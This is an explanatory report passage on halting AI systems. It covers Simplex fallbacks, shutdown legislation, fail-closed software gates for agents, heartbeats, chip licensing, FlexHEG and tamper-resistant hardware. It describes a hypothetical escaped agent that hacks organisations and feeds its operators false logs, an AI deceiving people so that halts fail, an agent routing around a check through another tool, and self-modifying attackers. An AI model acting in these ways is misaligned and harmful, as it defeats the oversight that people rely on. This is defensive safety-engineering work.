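Control engineers have used such an arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, since the 1990s. It has a high-performance controller that nobody fully trusts, a simple controller that can bring the system to a safe condition, and a monitor that selects which controller is active. In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) adapted it to machines controlled by neural networks, which they treat as untrustworthy by definition.

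Their design runs on a single chip. A hypervisor, a thin layer of software beneath the operating systems, divides the chip into two isolated virtual machines. One runs the neural network on Linux. The other, which they call the safe domain, holds the monitor and the simple controller and handles the sensors and motors. The neural network normally steers, but its commands must pass through the safe domain to reach a motor.

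The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover the pendulum. A pendulum's state is its angles and speeds, and the states from which the simple controller will always bring it back upright are called the controller's region of attraction. Nesti and colleagues estimated this region with Lyapunov analysis, a mathematical method that guarantees the estimate lies inside the true region. If the neural network pushes the pendulum towards the boundary, the monitor hands control to the simple controller, because waiting until the pendulum was visibly falling would be too late.

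This calculation works only when engineers can write equations for the machine and its dangers. In their second test, on a small wheeled rover with a camera and a laser scanner, Nesti and colleagues instead used a safety envelope, which is a set of limits such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance from obstacles. In both sets of experiments, the fallback prevented faults that the neural network would have caused. These are small physical systems with few things to measure, so the results are weak evidence about software agents, whose dangerous states are much harder to list.

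The design also comes close to a permit. Because the safe domain handles the motors, deleting it should leave the neural network with no way to move anything. But this would also remove the simple controller, so the pendulum would fall. The two domains also share one chip, so a hardware fault could disable both at once. A designer who relies on a fallback must therefore decide what the machine does when the fallback is missing, and for some machines the only good option is not to start.

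For a language model, the simpler controller could be an older and weaker model, an ordinary program, or a person. If thousands of companies used one model to watch for cyberattacks, and its developer learned that copies of the model were helping to plan an attack, switching it off would leave the companies undefended during an emergency. The developer could instead send their requests to the previous model, using instructions it had already rewritten and tested for this purpose, while the companies called in human analysts.

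Regulators could require such preparations, as they require backup power in hospitals. The reason to require them is that much of the harm from leaving a dangerous model running falls on people outside the company that runs it. A ready fallback makes stopping less disruptive, so the people in charge have less reason to hesitate.

Falling back on an older model from the same developer has three difficulties. The older model may share the fault, since the two probably have much of their training data and method in common. This would be a common-cause failure, the kind that dominates the reactor figures. The developer also has to keep enough chips available for the older model to take over the whole load at short notice. And somebody has to show that the weaker model does each job well enough, which may be easy for fraud alerts and hard for drug doses. The invoice agent doesn't need a backup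 model, because a clerk could take over with the list of 22 unpaid invoices.

### Cutting the electricity

Cutting the power is the halt most people think of first. Colgan and colleagues concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system quickly enough.

They chose a scenario well short of a threat to civilisation, because officials might disregard the legal obstacles in a great emergency. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model and trains it further for commercial cyber operations. The resulting agent runs on rented machines in a shared data centre, where the model's developer has no control over it. Over several weeks it breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and creates new credentials for itself. It then extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. Meanwhile it gives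 the firm false logs, so the firm's own monitoring doesn't detect any of this.

In this story the cheaper halts have already failed. Colgan and colleagues list four ways in which that can happen:

- The developer is unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons.
- The developer is unable to act.
- The AI has turned the system's own credentials and monitoring against it.
- Nobody can agree in time that the AI is out of control.

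A capable AI could make all four occur together, unlikely as that might seem, by deceiving or coercing the people responsible. Colgan and colleagues therefore argue that a hostile system would try to do this.

The paper identifies five ways an order to cut the power could fail. Among them, the building may be hard to find, the site may have backup power, and it may be unclear which institution has the legal authority. Finding the building is difficult because running a model takes far less computing than training it, so the sites that could host an escaped agent are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the ones that could have produced it.

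Backup power is the most concrete obstacle to a halt that works by cutting electricity. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on their own supplies. A reactor shuts down when its control rods lose current, but a data centre that loses grid power switches to batteries and generators, which its owners bought to keep it running. A power-based halt would have to act downstream of that equipment, at the machines themselves, so the data centre's operator or somebody inside the building would have to carry it out.

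For this reason Colgan and colleagues regard disconnection from the grid as "at best a weak backstop". They think that if the companies involved will not act voluntarily, the realistic route is a court order, which takes time. They also concede that a power cut is unlikely to work against an agent that can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue the order. Their scenario tests a last resort and is not a forecast, but it does suggest that a designer should not rely on whoever controls the electricity to halt the system.

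### What lawmakers ask for

Most legal proposals concern a stop that somebody orders. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Perez wrote in early October that Congress had still not enacted any federal regime for stopping AI.

The House bill would have the Secretary of Homeland Security require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. Unless the Secretary changed the definitions, the rules would cover hosted systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. After a "covered incident", the Secretary could order a proportionate stop. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to comply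 in the meantime or face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

The Secretary would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version. This is the closest the bill comes to requiring a fallback, but the Secretary would only have to consider one.

The bill's definition of a covered incident comes close to including the loss of a safety component. It includes an AI system that, outside structured testing, alters its safety restrictions without authorisation or subverts a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The invoice agent would meet the definition if it were large enough and deleted its own gate, but nothing in the bill would make it stop. The company would have 15 days to report the incident after learning of it, and officials would have to decide whether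 to issue an order. If an engineer deleted the gate by mistake, the definition would apparently not apply until the agent did something seriously wrong.

California has no such law either, though its plans have gone further. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully. On 18 September 2026 he signed an executive order reopening the question. The order gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law but did not require anyone to install a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

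Their report proposes that companies prepare independently verified procedures for shutting down their models, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state could use this power when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing the Anadolu news agency).

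Under the recommendations, outside specialists would also regularly test whether a model can resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. The article adds that the state admits models already on independent outside servers are hard to disable.

None of this is binding yet. On 1 December, Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations and that he would issue another order the following week to speed up preparations (CalMatters, *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law.

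Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring or medical devices, must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". Perez objects that the Act does not settle the hard questions, including what counts as a safe state and who is responsible if nobody acts in time. Article 15 adds that developers may make a system robust through redundancy, which can include "backup or fail-safe plans". A fail-safe plan could be an automatic halt on the loss of a monitor, but the article makes such plans optional and does not define them.

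So a company could satisfy any of these texts with a working stop button, even if the system keeps running after its monitor is removed. None of them has an equivalent of criterion 23 in the reactor rules, which covers what the protection system must do when it is disconnected or loses power. A designer who wants that behaviour in an AI system has to specify it independently, because these texts don't require it.

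Perez surveyed forty governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven had binding requirements about stopping. None fully explained how the parties should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve, or when the system may start again. The gap on restarting matters for a permit too, because an operator who has lost a day's business to a false trip will want to restart at once.

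Perez also examined 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI and found that in about 80% of them nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, people mostly lacked the legal authority or an institution able to act when the harm involved information or money, and the technical means when it was physical or involved AI agents. Two language models sorted the incidents, so the exact percentages may be off. If the pattern is right, giving officials the power to order a stop will not achieve much for agents until engineers have built a way to carry out the order.

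## Software that will not run without its safety gate

Particle accelerators can already stop without an order from anyone. At CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) sends two beams of protons around a ring 27 kilometres long. Each beam can hold 364 megajoules, about the energy of 87 kilograms of TNT, and a stray beam can wreck the equipment around it. CERN's engineers therefore designed the LHC to stop the beams if a continuous signal is lost. Several recent gates for AI agents use the same principle, though they run on components that are much harder to trust.

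### The permit loop of a particle accelerator

In *Beam Transfer and Machine Protection* (2016), a permit is the yes-or-no result of combining reports from many systems. García-Argos, Denz and colleagues (2015), in *Fibre Monitoring System for the Beam Permit Loops at the LHC*, and Schmidt (2016), in *Machine Protection and Interlock Systems for Circular Machines*, describe how the LHC uses one:

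1. Monitoring systems around the ring each report whether the beam may continue. They include more than 3,600 detectors that pick up particles escaping from the beam.
2. Each system reports to one of 17 controllers. A controller has a local permit only if all its inputs are positive.
3. A signal travels from controller to controller through optical fibres. A controller passes it on only while it has its local permit. Each beam has two such signals, which travel in opposite directions.
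4. If the signal stops reaching the dumping system, fast magnets called kickers push the beam out of the ring and into a block that absorbs it.

A broken fibre therefore has the same effect as a detector that has found a problem. Schmidt states that if the cable that triggers the kickers, the last link in the chain, comes loose, the kickers must fire and operation must stop. A cut wire also shuts down a reactor, but there the control rods fall under their own weight. Kickers need electricity, so CERN has to keep the energy to fire them ready at all times.

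The permit signal is also harder to imitate than a steady current because it switches on and off about nine million times a second. A component stuck at a constant output should therefore not produce a valid permit. The holding coil of a reactor's trip breaker has no such protection against a stuck driver card.

The loop responds to the loss of safety equipment as well as to danger. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) explains that certain faults in the beam-loss detectors withdraw the permit even if the detectors have measured nothing wrong. If the ring is empty, no beam can enter without a permit. Operators can mask some inputs during setup, but only with a beam too weak to do serious damage, and the masks lapse automatically when the beam becomes stronger. An operator of AI agents could copy that rule by letting an agent run without its gate only on test accounts.

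The whole sequence takes up to about 270 microseconds, or three turns of the beam, according to *Machine Protection and Operation for LHC* (2016). CERN needs that speed because, as Schmidt calculates, if the power supply to one set of magnets fails, the beam starts to shift within a millisecond and would hit protective equipment within ten milliseconds. Because the loop is so sensitive, it sometimes trips unnecessarily. García-Argos and colleagues suspect that several unnecessary dumps happened because the fibres, which run through radioactive areas, had begun to transmit less light.

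Schmidt also advises against making critical protection depend on complex software, an operating system or the general computer network, but a safety gate for AI agents usually depends on all three.

### Four requirements for a software gate

Dobrin and Chmiel published their gate in June 2026 as the Unfireable Safety Kernel. They require four properties of any gate that is to control an agent instead of merely asking for its cooperation:

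- **Process separation.** The gate runs as its own program with its own memory.
- **Enforcement before the action, on the only path.** The agent has no route to a consequential action except through the gate.
- **Fail-closed behaviour.** This applies both to single actions and to the agent as a whole.
- **Signed evidence outside the agent's reach.** Someone who trusts neither the agent nor its host can check what the gate decided.

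The "only path" requirement is the hardest to meet. Dobrin and Chmiel complain that competing products rely on the agent's own program to call the check. They mention the launch material for one such product, Galileo Agent Control, which describes an agent that avoided a check on its output by taking the same action through a different tool.

Other designs state the requirement but provide no mechanism to enforce it. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for another agent gate, declares any route around the gate "non-conformant" but does not block such routes. *aiAuthZ* (2026) puts its gate on a separate machine and acknowledges that an agent that keeps its own built-in tools can act without consulting the gate. Whether the gate is the only path depends on how the operator sets up the system.

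For the invoice agent, this means giving only the gate the payment key and configuring the payment service to reject connections from anywhere else. An installation that omits any of the four checkpoints fails Dobrin and Chmiel's deployment checklist. They also supply a hook that requests the kernel's permission before an agent written in Python loads new code. The hook runs inside the agent's process, so it is a weaker barrier than the kernel.

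Fail-closed behaviour is easier to specify, and it is largely the same across the recent designs. In *Before the Tool Call* (2026), the gate denies a request if the agent's credential has expired or if the gate cannot load its rules. Faramesh can also defer the action until somebody can decide. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) objects to gates that add several risk signals into one number, because low readings on some signals can outweigh a serious problem with another. In its design, every required check must pass, and an unknown result counts as a failure.

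A gate that refused every action would be dangerous if a robot arm were pressing on somebody's hand. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a gate for robots that take instructions from a language model, and it therefore authorises a few emergency actions in advance. If the gate, its clock or the network fails, the robot is still allowed to stop moving, release a dangerous force, return to a marked safe position or ask for help, but all other actions stay blocked. *AuthGuard-R* also warns engineers not to let the robot carry out the model's raw command merely because the gate has crashed.

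### What stops the agent and what only leaves evidence

The table sorts the parts of Dobrin and Chmiel's kernel by whether they halt the agent.

| Part of the design | What happens when something is wrong | Does it halt the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Check at start-up | The agent does not start without a working gate | Yes |
| Approval of each request | The action fails if the reply is missing, late or invalid | It blocks that action |
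| Contact during operation | The agent stops consequential actions once the gate has been gone too long | Yes |
| Operator's autonomy limit | At zero, the gate refuses every change the system proposes to itself | Yes, but a person must set it |
| Signed log | An outsider can detect a changed or missing entry | No |
| Fingerprint of the gate program | A background process raises an alert if the program differs from the released version | No |
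| Search for unchecked actions | The same process looks for actions that skipped the expected checkpoints | No |

On the agent's side, a piece of code called a circuit breaker tracks whether the gate is responding. While the gate responds, the breaker passes each request on. If the gate stops responding, the breaker opens and refuses requests immediately. After a waiting period, it lets one trial request through and holds back the others until that one finishes. An agent that can rewrite this code could ignore the breaker, so the payment service must also reject any request without a valid approval.

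Those approvals expire and work only once, so nobody can reuse a recorded one. The oscillation in CERN's fibres similarly prevents a stuck wire from passing as a valid signal.

The log is a separate service that only adds entries. It computes a fingerprint of each entry, a short number that changes if anyone alters the text. It combines the fingerprints, pair by pair, into a single number for the whole log and signs that number. If somebody deletes the record of a fraudulent payment, the final number changes. Cutting off the most recent entries leaves a log that looks complete, but an outsider who kept an earlier signed number will find that it no longer matches the log. Browser makers and others use the same method to catch companies that issue false certificates for websites. The method works only if someone outside the operator's control saves the signed numbers and compares them.

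The gate program's fingerprint works similarly. The operator publishes a signed fingerprint of the released version, and the background process checks that the running copy matches it. A mismatch means that somebody has replaced or modified the gate, which is about the worst thing that can happen in this design, but it only triggers an alert. At the LHC, a detector that fails a critical self-check can withdraw the permit. An operator who wanted the same behaviour would have to connect the alert to the approvals and accept a halt whenever somebody updated the gate but forgot to publish the new fingerprint.

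### How Dobrin and Chmiel tested the kernel

Dobrin is the chief executive of ARYA Labs and Chmiel is its chief technology officer, and the kernel governs the company's own product. *ARYA* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) describes this product as a deterministic "world model", which predicts how a situation will develop, and contrasts it with large language models. The system consists of many small specialised models and physics calculations. It also proposes changes to its own components, which is a good reason to put a gate in front of it.

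They tested the kernel on an exact copy of the production system. The simulated attacker could forge and replay the operator's approvals, create its own signing keys, and disguise which part of the system it was trying to change. In the final stage, the attacker was a self-modifying agent that tried to rewrite the protected core, which includes the rules, the autonomy limits and the kernel itself.

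| What they tested | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The decision code alone | 100 requests | No bypass |
| The decision code on a clean virtual machine | 102 requests | No bypass |
| The compiled kernel within the full software | 6,038 requests, of which 3,015 were forgeries | No bypass |
| Self-modifying attacker | 1,000 changes | All 704 aimed at the core refused, 296 harmless ones allowed |
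| The same attacker with the autonomy limit at zero | 300 changes | All refused, including 91 harmless ones |

The first three rows make up the 6,240 authorisation requests that Dobrin and Chmiel report. The 296 approvals matter too, because a gate that refused every request would also have had no bypasses.

The number of attempts makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Eide and colleagues treated a clean record as half a failure when they estimated failure rates for reactor trips. Applied to the 704 attempts on the core, that method would put the chance of a bypass at about 1 in 1,400 per attempt. But it assumes each attempt is a fresh chance for something to go wrong. The kernel gives the same answer to the same request, and it refused all 704 attempts because changes to the core need the operator's signed authorisation. Repeating an attack on a fixed rule adds little evidence. The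 variety of attacks is more informative. Dobrin and Chmiel list eight types for the tests of the decision code, and they say the results do not cover other types.

The campaign also measured only decisions, and Dobrin and Chmiel did not confirm that an approved change was then made and kept. The gate was present throughout, so the campaign provides little evidence about what happens when it is missing. Six smaller tests in their list address that case more directly. They check, for example, that the agent's side treats a timeout or an error from the kernel as a refusal.

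Two mathematical proofs support the fail-closed claim. The first shows, for a simplified model of the gate, that a gate with fail-closed settings lets an action through only if the kernel answered "allow" and no communication error occurred. The second covers the actual code that the circuit breaker uses to decide whether a request may go ahead. A tool called Kani checked that code for all twelve possible inputs, which combine the breaker's three states with whether the waiting period is over and whether a trial request is under way. Dobrin and Chmiel also run the twelve cases as an ordinary test.

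The second proof is solid but covers very little code. Neither proof covers the log, the evaluation of the operator's rules, or the code that signs and verifies approvals. Dobrin and Chmiel only tested those parts. A proof about the gate also cannot show that an operator has closed every other route to the payment service.

The tests also excluded attackers who could read the operator's signing key or change the settings of the component that holds the rules. Anyone who obtained that key could approve changes to the core, and the version in production does not yet require several people to approve them together.

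ARYA Labs has not yet commissioned an outside team to attack a live installation, so the results come from the company testing its own product against an attacker it designed. A language model with command-line access might look for ways around the gate that are not on the list. The kernel is still a useful reference design because it is open source and others can repeat many of the tests. However, the self-modification campaign ran inside a larger system that is not part of the public code.

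### How many missed heartbeats to tolerate

An agent also needs to detect a missing gate when it isn't making requests. The usual method is a heartbeat. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 invoice agents, and the gate sends each one a heartbeat every 10 seconds. That makes 8,640 heartbeats per agent per day, or 8.64 million in total. Suppose the network loses one heartbeat in 1,000, at random.

| The agent halts after | False halts per day | Longest time without the gate | Actions in that time, at five a second |
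|---|---|---|---|
| 1 missed heartbeat | 8,640 | 10 seconds | 50 |
| 2 in a row | about 9 | 20 seconds | 100 |
| 3 in a row | about 0.009, or one every 116 days | 30 seconds | 150 |

Halting after a single lost heartbeat would make the system unusable, because each agent would stop needlessly between eight and nine times a day. The chance of losing three in a row is 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion, which gives about 0.009 expected false halts over 8.64 million heartbeats. Each additional lost heartbeat the system tolerates before halting cuts false halts by a factor of 1,000 and adds only 10 seconds of exposure.

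Sending heartbeats more often looks even better. With one heartbeat a second and a halt after four lost heartbeats, the calculation gives about one false halt in 32 years and an exposure of four seconds, or 20 actions.

The figure of 150 actions applies to an agent that relies on the heartbeat alone. If every payment needs its own approval, a missing gate blocks the next payment immediately, and the heartbeat stops an agent that might otherwise try another route. Heartbeats matter most for actions that the gate does not approve one by one, such as steering a machine or running code on a rented computer. For these actions, the tolerance must be shorter than the time the agent would need to do serious harm, just as the LHC's loop must act before the beam reaches the equipment.

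Operators often have a tool for this already. Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run programs across large numbers of machines, can check whether a program is healthy, by default every 10 seconds, according to its *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes*. Kubernetes' *Configure Liveness, Readiness and Startup Probes* gives an example in which Kubernetes kills and restarts a program after the check fails three times.

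Developers can easily attach such a check to the wrong program. If they attach it to the gate, Kubernetes restarts the gate when it crashes, but the agent keeps running while the gate is down. To halt the agent, the check must be on the agent and must fail when the gate does not respond. Kubernetes will restart the agent after killing it, so the agent must also be built not to start until the gate is running again.

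### When every agent loses the gate at once

The figure of 0.009 assumes that losing one heartbeat doesn't make losing the next more likely. In real networks it usually does. For example, if the switch that connects the gate to the agents fails, every heartbeat is lost until somebody repairs the switch.

If this happens for 40 seconds once a month, all 1,000 agents miss at least three heartbeats in a row and halt together. That averages about 33 false halts a day, nearly 4,000 times the number in the table. The rapid schedule does no better, because the same outage blocks about 40 of its heartbeats. Treating missed heartbeats as independent is the same mistake as treating two identical driver cards in a reactor as independent, except that here the shared cause produces false trips instead of missed ones.

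Google had a much larger failure of this kind on 12 June 2025. Its Service Control system checks every request to Google Cloud for authorisation and usage limits, according to the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes (2025). Two weeks earlier, Google had added a new check to Service Control and installed it region by region, according to the company's report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). The gradual installation did not expose the fault, because the faulty code ran only after a particular kind of policy change. When that change arrived, Service Control tried to read data that did not exist, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

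The outage spread to companies that depended on Google. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025) reports that several of the company's services were down or badly degraded for 2 hours and 56 minutes. Google later promised to rebuild Service Control to fail open, according to the trade site Cyber Security News.

That may be sensible for usage limits, where letting a few customers exceed their quota for an hour does less harm than stopping everyone. For a gate that exists to prevent harm, the same choice would remove the protection whenever the gate broke. But an operator whose 1,000 agents have just stopped for three hours will feel the same pressure to make it. Testing each rule change on a few agents first would help, since Google rolled out the program gradually but not the policy that triggered the fault.

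Another remedy is to run a copy of the gate on each agent's own machine, so that the agent and gate don't depend on a shared network to communicate. However, the agent may have administrator rights on that machine, which could let it tamper with the gate. The copies would still share the same code and rules, so a bad policy change could stop them all.

### A gate that is present but wrong

A gate can be running and match its fingerprint but still give permission under the wrong rule. If a clerk sets the invoice agent's payment limit to 100,000 euros instead of 10,000, the fingerprint doesn't change, because it covers the program and not the rules. The heartbeat still arrives on time, and the log correctly records that the gate approved a payment of 90,000 euros. The fail-closed proof doesn't rule out wrong settings either, because it assumes that the operator chose the fail-closed ones.

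Updates can introduce similar errors. Dobrin and Chmiel first wrote their kernel in Python and then rewrote it in Rust, a language that prevents some common security faults. Before switching over, they sent the same 1,000 requests to both versions, and the results matched every time. But the first full comparison on the live system found nine differences that the routine sample had missed, including changes in the kernel's decisions. Some of these differences may have come from outdated tests rather than faults in the kernel.

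An agent may also do harm through a series of requests that are each acceptable on their own. aiAuthZ describes this as a limit of its design, which checks each request against a list of permitted tools and values. The invoice agent might have permission to update a supplier's bank details and to pay that supplier. An attacker who tricks the agent into replacing the bank details with their own and then paying the supplier can steal the money, even though both requests were validly approved. A gate that uses a language model to judge the purpose of a request might detect the pattern, but an attacker can mislead such a model into giving a lower risk score.

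The LHC has the same weakness. Sakharov points out that several of its protection systems rely on a single source of data on the beam's energy and intensity. An undetected fault in that source could leave permits in place when the systems should have withdrawn them. CERN reduces the risk by testing the critical chains, from the monitoring systems to the dump, before it runs the beam.

The operator of a software gate can make such a test part of the heartbeat. At random intervals, a separate program submits a forbidden payment to the gate, and the agents lose their permit if the gate approves it. The clerk's misplaced zero would then stop the agents within minutes, but only if the tests included a payment between 10,000 and 100,000 euros.

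## Chips and machines that stop without authorisation

A software gate offers no protection once somebody copies a model's weights and runs them in a program without the gate. But a large model needs many expensive chips, and only a few companies design them. If those chips needed regular permission to work, anyone who had copied the weights would need that permission too.

### How a chip's licence runs out

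In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed such a system for the specialised chips in AI data centres. A security module on each chip would stop the chip from operating unless its firmware, the built-in software that runs the hardware, was valid and up to date. The module could also require a current operating licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. Some commercial hardware already works this way, and chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple contain many of the necessary parts.

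Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a minimal version that some existing chips might receive as a firmware update:

1. The regulator writes a small file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. It signs the file with a secret key.
2. The owner loads the file onto the chip. The chip needs no network connection, and the owner could even request the file by email.
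3. The chip checks the signature, and checks that the file names this chip. The licence number must also be higher than any the chip has used before.
4. If everything matches, the chip records the licence number in memory that the owner cannot rewrite and adds the allowance to a counter.
5. The counter falls as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence, and without one it refuses to compute.

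Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip that ticks 1.7 billion times a second would use them up in just under a week.

The counter tracks use rather than time, so an unused licence never expires. An owner could hoard licences and keep running the chip long after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators issue new licences only after the chip provides signed proof that it has used its old ones. An expiry date would also solve the problem, but the chip would then need a clock that its owner cannot turn back.

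Storing the record of used licences is also difficult. The safest place is a set of microscopic fuses, which a chip can blow once and never restore, but existing chips may have only tens or hundreds to spare. Petrie proposes instead that the chip send a fresh random number with each request and accept only a licence made for that number.

A chip without a licence could slow down instead of stopping. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes chips that either deactivate or limit their functions when somebody moves them to an unauthorised area. Slowing down would give an honest owner time to save work, but 10,000 chips at a tenth of their speed can still do the work of 1,000 at full speed.

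### One week or one day

The length of the licence determines how much an owner can still compute after the regulator refuses to renew it. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about half the peak rate that *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives for Nvidia's H100 on low-precision arithmetic. A week has 604,800 seconds, so if every chip has just renewed a one-week licence, the company can still perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

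The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and one week's licence covers 60% of that number. A model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 200 billion operations to produce each token (a word or part of one), so it could produce up to 30 trillion tokens on one week's licence.

A one-day licence cuts the remainder to a seventh but causes more false stops. The table assumes that the licence dates are spread evenly, that each chip renews only when its licence runs out, and that one renewal in 10,000 fails because of a clerical or network error. It also assumes that the licensing service breaks down once a year for 24 hours.

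| 10,000 chips | One-week licence | One-day licence |
|---|---|---|
| Operations left after a refusal, at most | 6 × 10²⁴ | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| Renewals a year | 520,000 | 3.65 million |
| False stops a year from failed renewals | 52 | 365 |
| Chips stopped by the 24-hour breakdown | about 1,430 | 10,000 |
| Hours of chip time lost in the breakdown | about 17,000 | 120,000 |
| Fuses used per chip in five years | 260 | about 1,825 |

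Even the weekly figures are too optimistic for a training run that needs all 10,000 chips at once, because the run would stop when the first licence expired.

Renewing early prevents most of these stops. If chips with weekly licences request the next one when two days remain, a 24-hour breakdown stops none of them. But an owner who has just renewed then has nine days of permission instead of seven. No schedule avoids this trade-off, because a chip receives no new licence whether the licensing service has broken down or the regulator has decided to stop the chip, so one that can run through a day-long breakdown can also run for a day after that decision.

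A licence limits how long stolen, smuggled or rogue hardware stays useful, but even a one-day licence would expire far too late to interrupt an attack. To do that, the operator of the invoice agent would still need the gate and short-lived payment keys.

### Thousands of switches on one chip

Petrie's firmware version depends on one check, which an attacker with physical access to the chip may be able to defeat. Petrie and Aarne describe the usual method, which is to disturb the chip's voltage at the exact moment it verifies the firmware's signature. An unprotected chip can then accept false firmware as genuine.

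*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes putting thousands of small circuits called security blocks on each chip. Each block allows a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data, to run only while the block has its own licence. A block's usage allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers up. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks on every chip without damaging the circuits they control.

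A single block that fails to give permission when it should can spoil a chip's whole calculation, whereas one faulty channel cannot stop a reactor. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of this defect, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would contain a defective one. Petrie concedes that flawed blocks could prevent lawful use, but expects that chip designers can control the risk with methods they already use for other circuits.

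Thousands of identical blocks would also share any design mistake, as the paired driver cards in Westinghouse reactors did. Petrie proposes mixing several designs on the same chip, including one that uses no cryptography and relies on a long secret shared with the regulator. Nobody has yet shown that this works on a physical chip, since the paper describes a design and not a prototype.

### A guard on the data path

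A licence by itself is only a dead man's switch, like the keep-alive message that Nitzberg suggested for data-centre chips. It becomes a permit from the safety component only if something checks how the chip is being used.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, are an attempt to build that check into the hardware. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) outlined a secure auxiliary processor that would check whether a computation complied with agreed rules. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) developed the idea in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a three-part report for ARIA, a British government research agency.

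FlexHEG has two main parts. A guarantee processor monitors the AI chip and checks the rules, and a secure enclosure protects the processor and the chip from physical interference. In the strongest version, the guarantee processor controls an "interlock", a component on the only path by which data and instructions reach the AI chip. Removing the interlock would therefore cut the chip off from both. Dobrin and Chmiel ask operators to create such an "only path" in software, where a forgotten connection can bypass it. The path in FlexHEG is easier to inspect because it is the only entrance to a sealed enclosure.

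The guarantee processor can also control which other chips its chip works with, which matters because large models run on many chips together. It encrypts outgoing data and gives the key only to approved chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to other chips would take about 3% of its computing power, and encrypting the traffic to its memory about 11%.

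Recognising a missing safety component is harder. Petrie and Aarne point out that a single AI chip, seen in isolation, may appear only to be multiplying matrices, and the multiplications are the same with or without a payment gate. A more workable approach is attestation, in which the computer that manages the chips proves which software it loaded, including the gate, and the regulator renews the licence only after receiving that proof. If somebody deleted the gate, the chips would keep running until their current licences expired, and then stop.

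*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still called FlexHEG modules "conceptual" and recommended pursuing simpler licences in parallel. Some experimental work has tested parts of the idea. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that monitors an AI chip through detailed measurements of its power use. Fist (2024) cites a November 2023 demonstration in which the Future of Life Institute and the security company Mithril Security used the security module of an Intel processor to restrict unauthorised use of a model. Neither is a chip that halts when somebody removes its safety components.

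### What happens when somebody opens the box

Banks have protected computers with self-erasing enclosures for decades. Their security modules hold the keys that protect customers' PINs, and early models stored those keys in memory that needed constant power. *Tamper Resistance* explains that manufacturers ran the power supply through switches on the lid. Opening the lid cut the power and erased the keys, which engineers call zeroisation. As in a reactor, the loss of current triggered the protective action without anyone having to decide.

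Attackers then cut through the casing instead of opening the lid. Manufacturers responded by adding sensors, and eventually built modules such as IBM's 4758, which had a membrane of zigzag conducting tracks around its electronics. Cutting into the membrane was likely to break a track and erase the keys. The 4758 was the first commercial product to reach the top level of FIPS 140, the US government's four-level standard for such devices. Researchers at Cambridge spent much of 2000 to 2005 attacking it and never defeated the hardware, but they found that a programmer with access to the host computer could make the module leak PINs or keys by sending it a series of permitted commands.

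Below about −20°C, memory can keep its contents for several seconds after the power is cut, and at liquid nitrogen temperature for minutes, long enough for an attacker to cut out the memory and read it. Better modules therefore treat extreme cold as an attack. But the hold of a cargo aircraft can reach −40°C, so air freight can trigger this defence, and *Tamper Resistance* mentions modules bought on eBay that no longer worked when they arrived.

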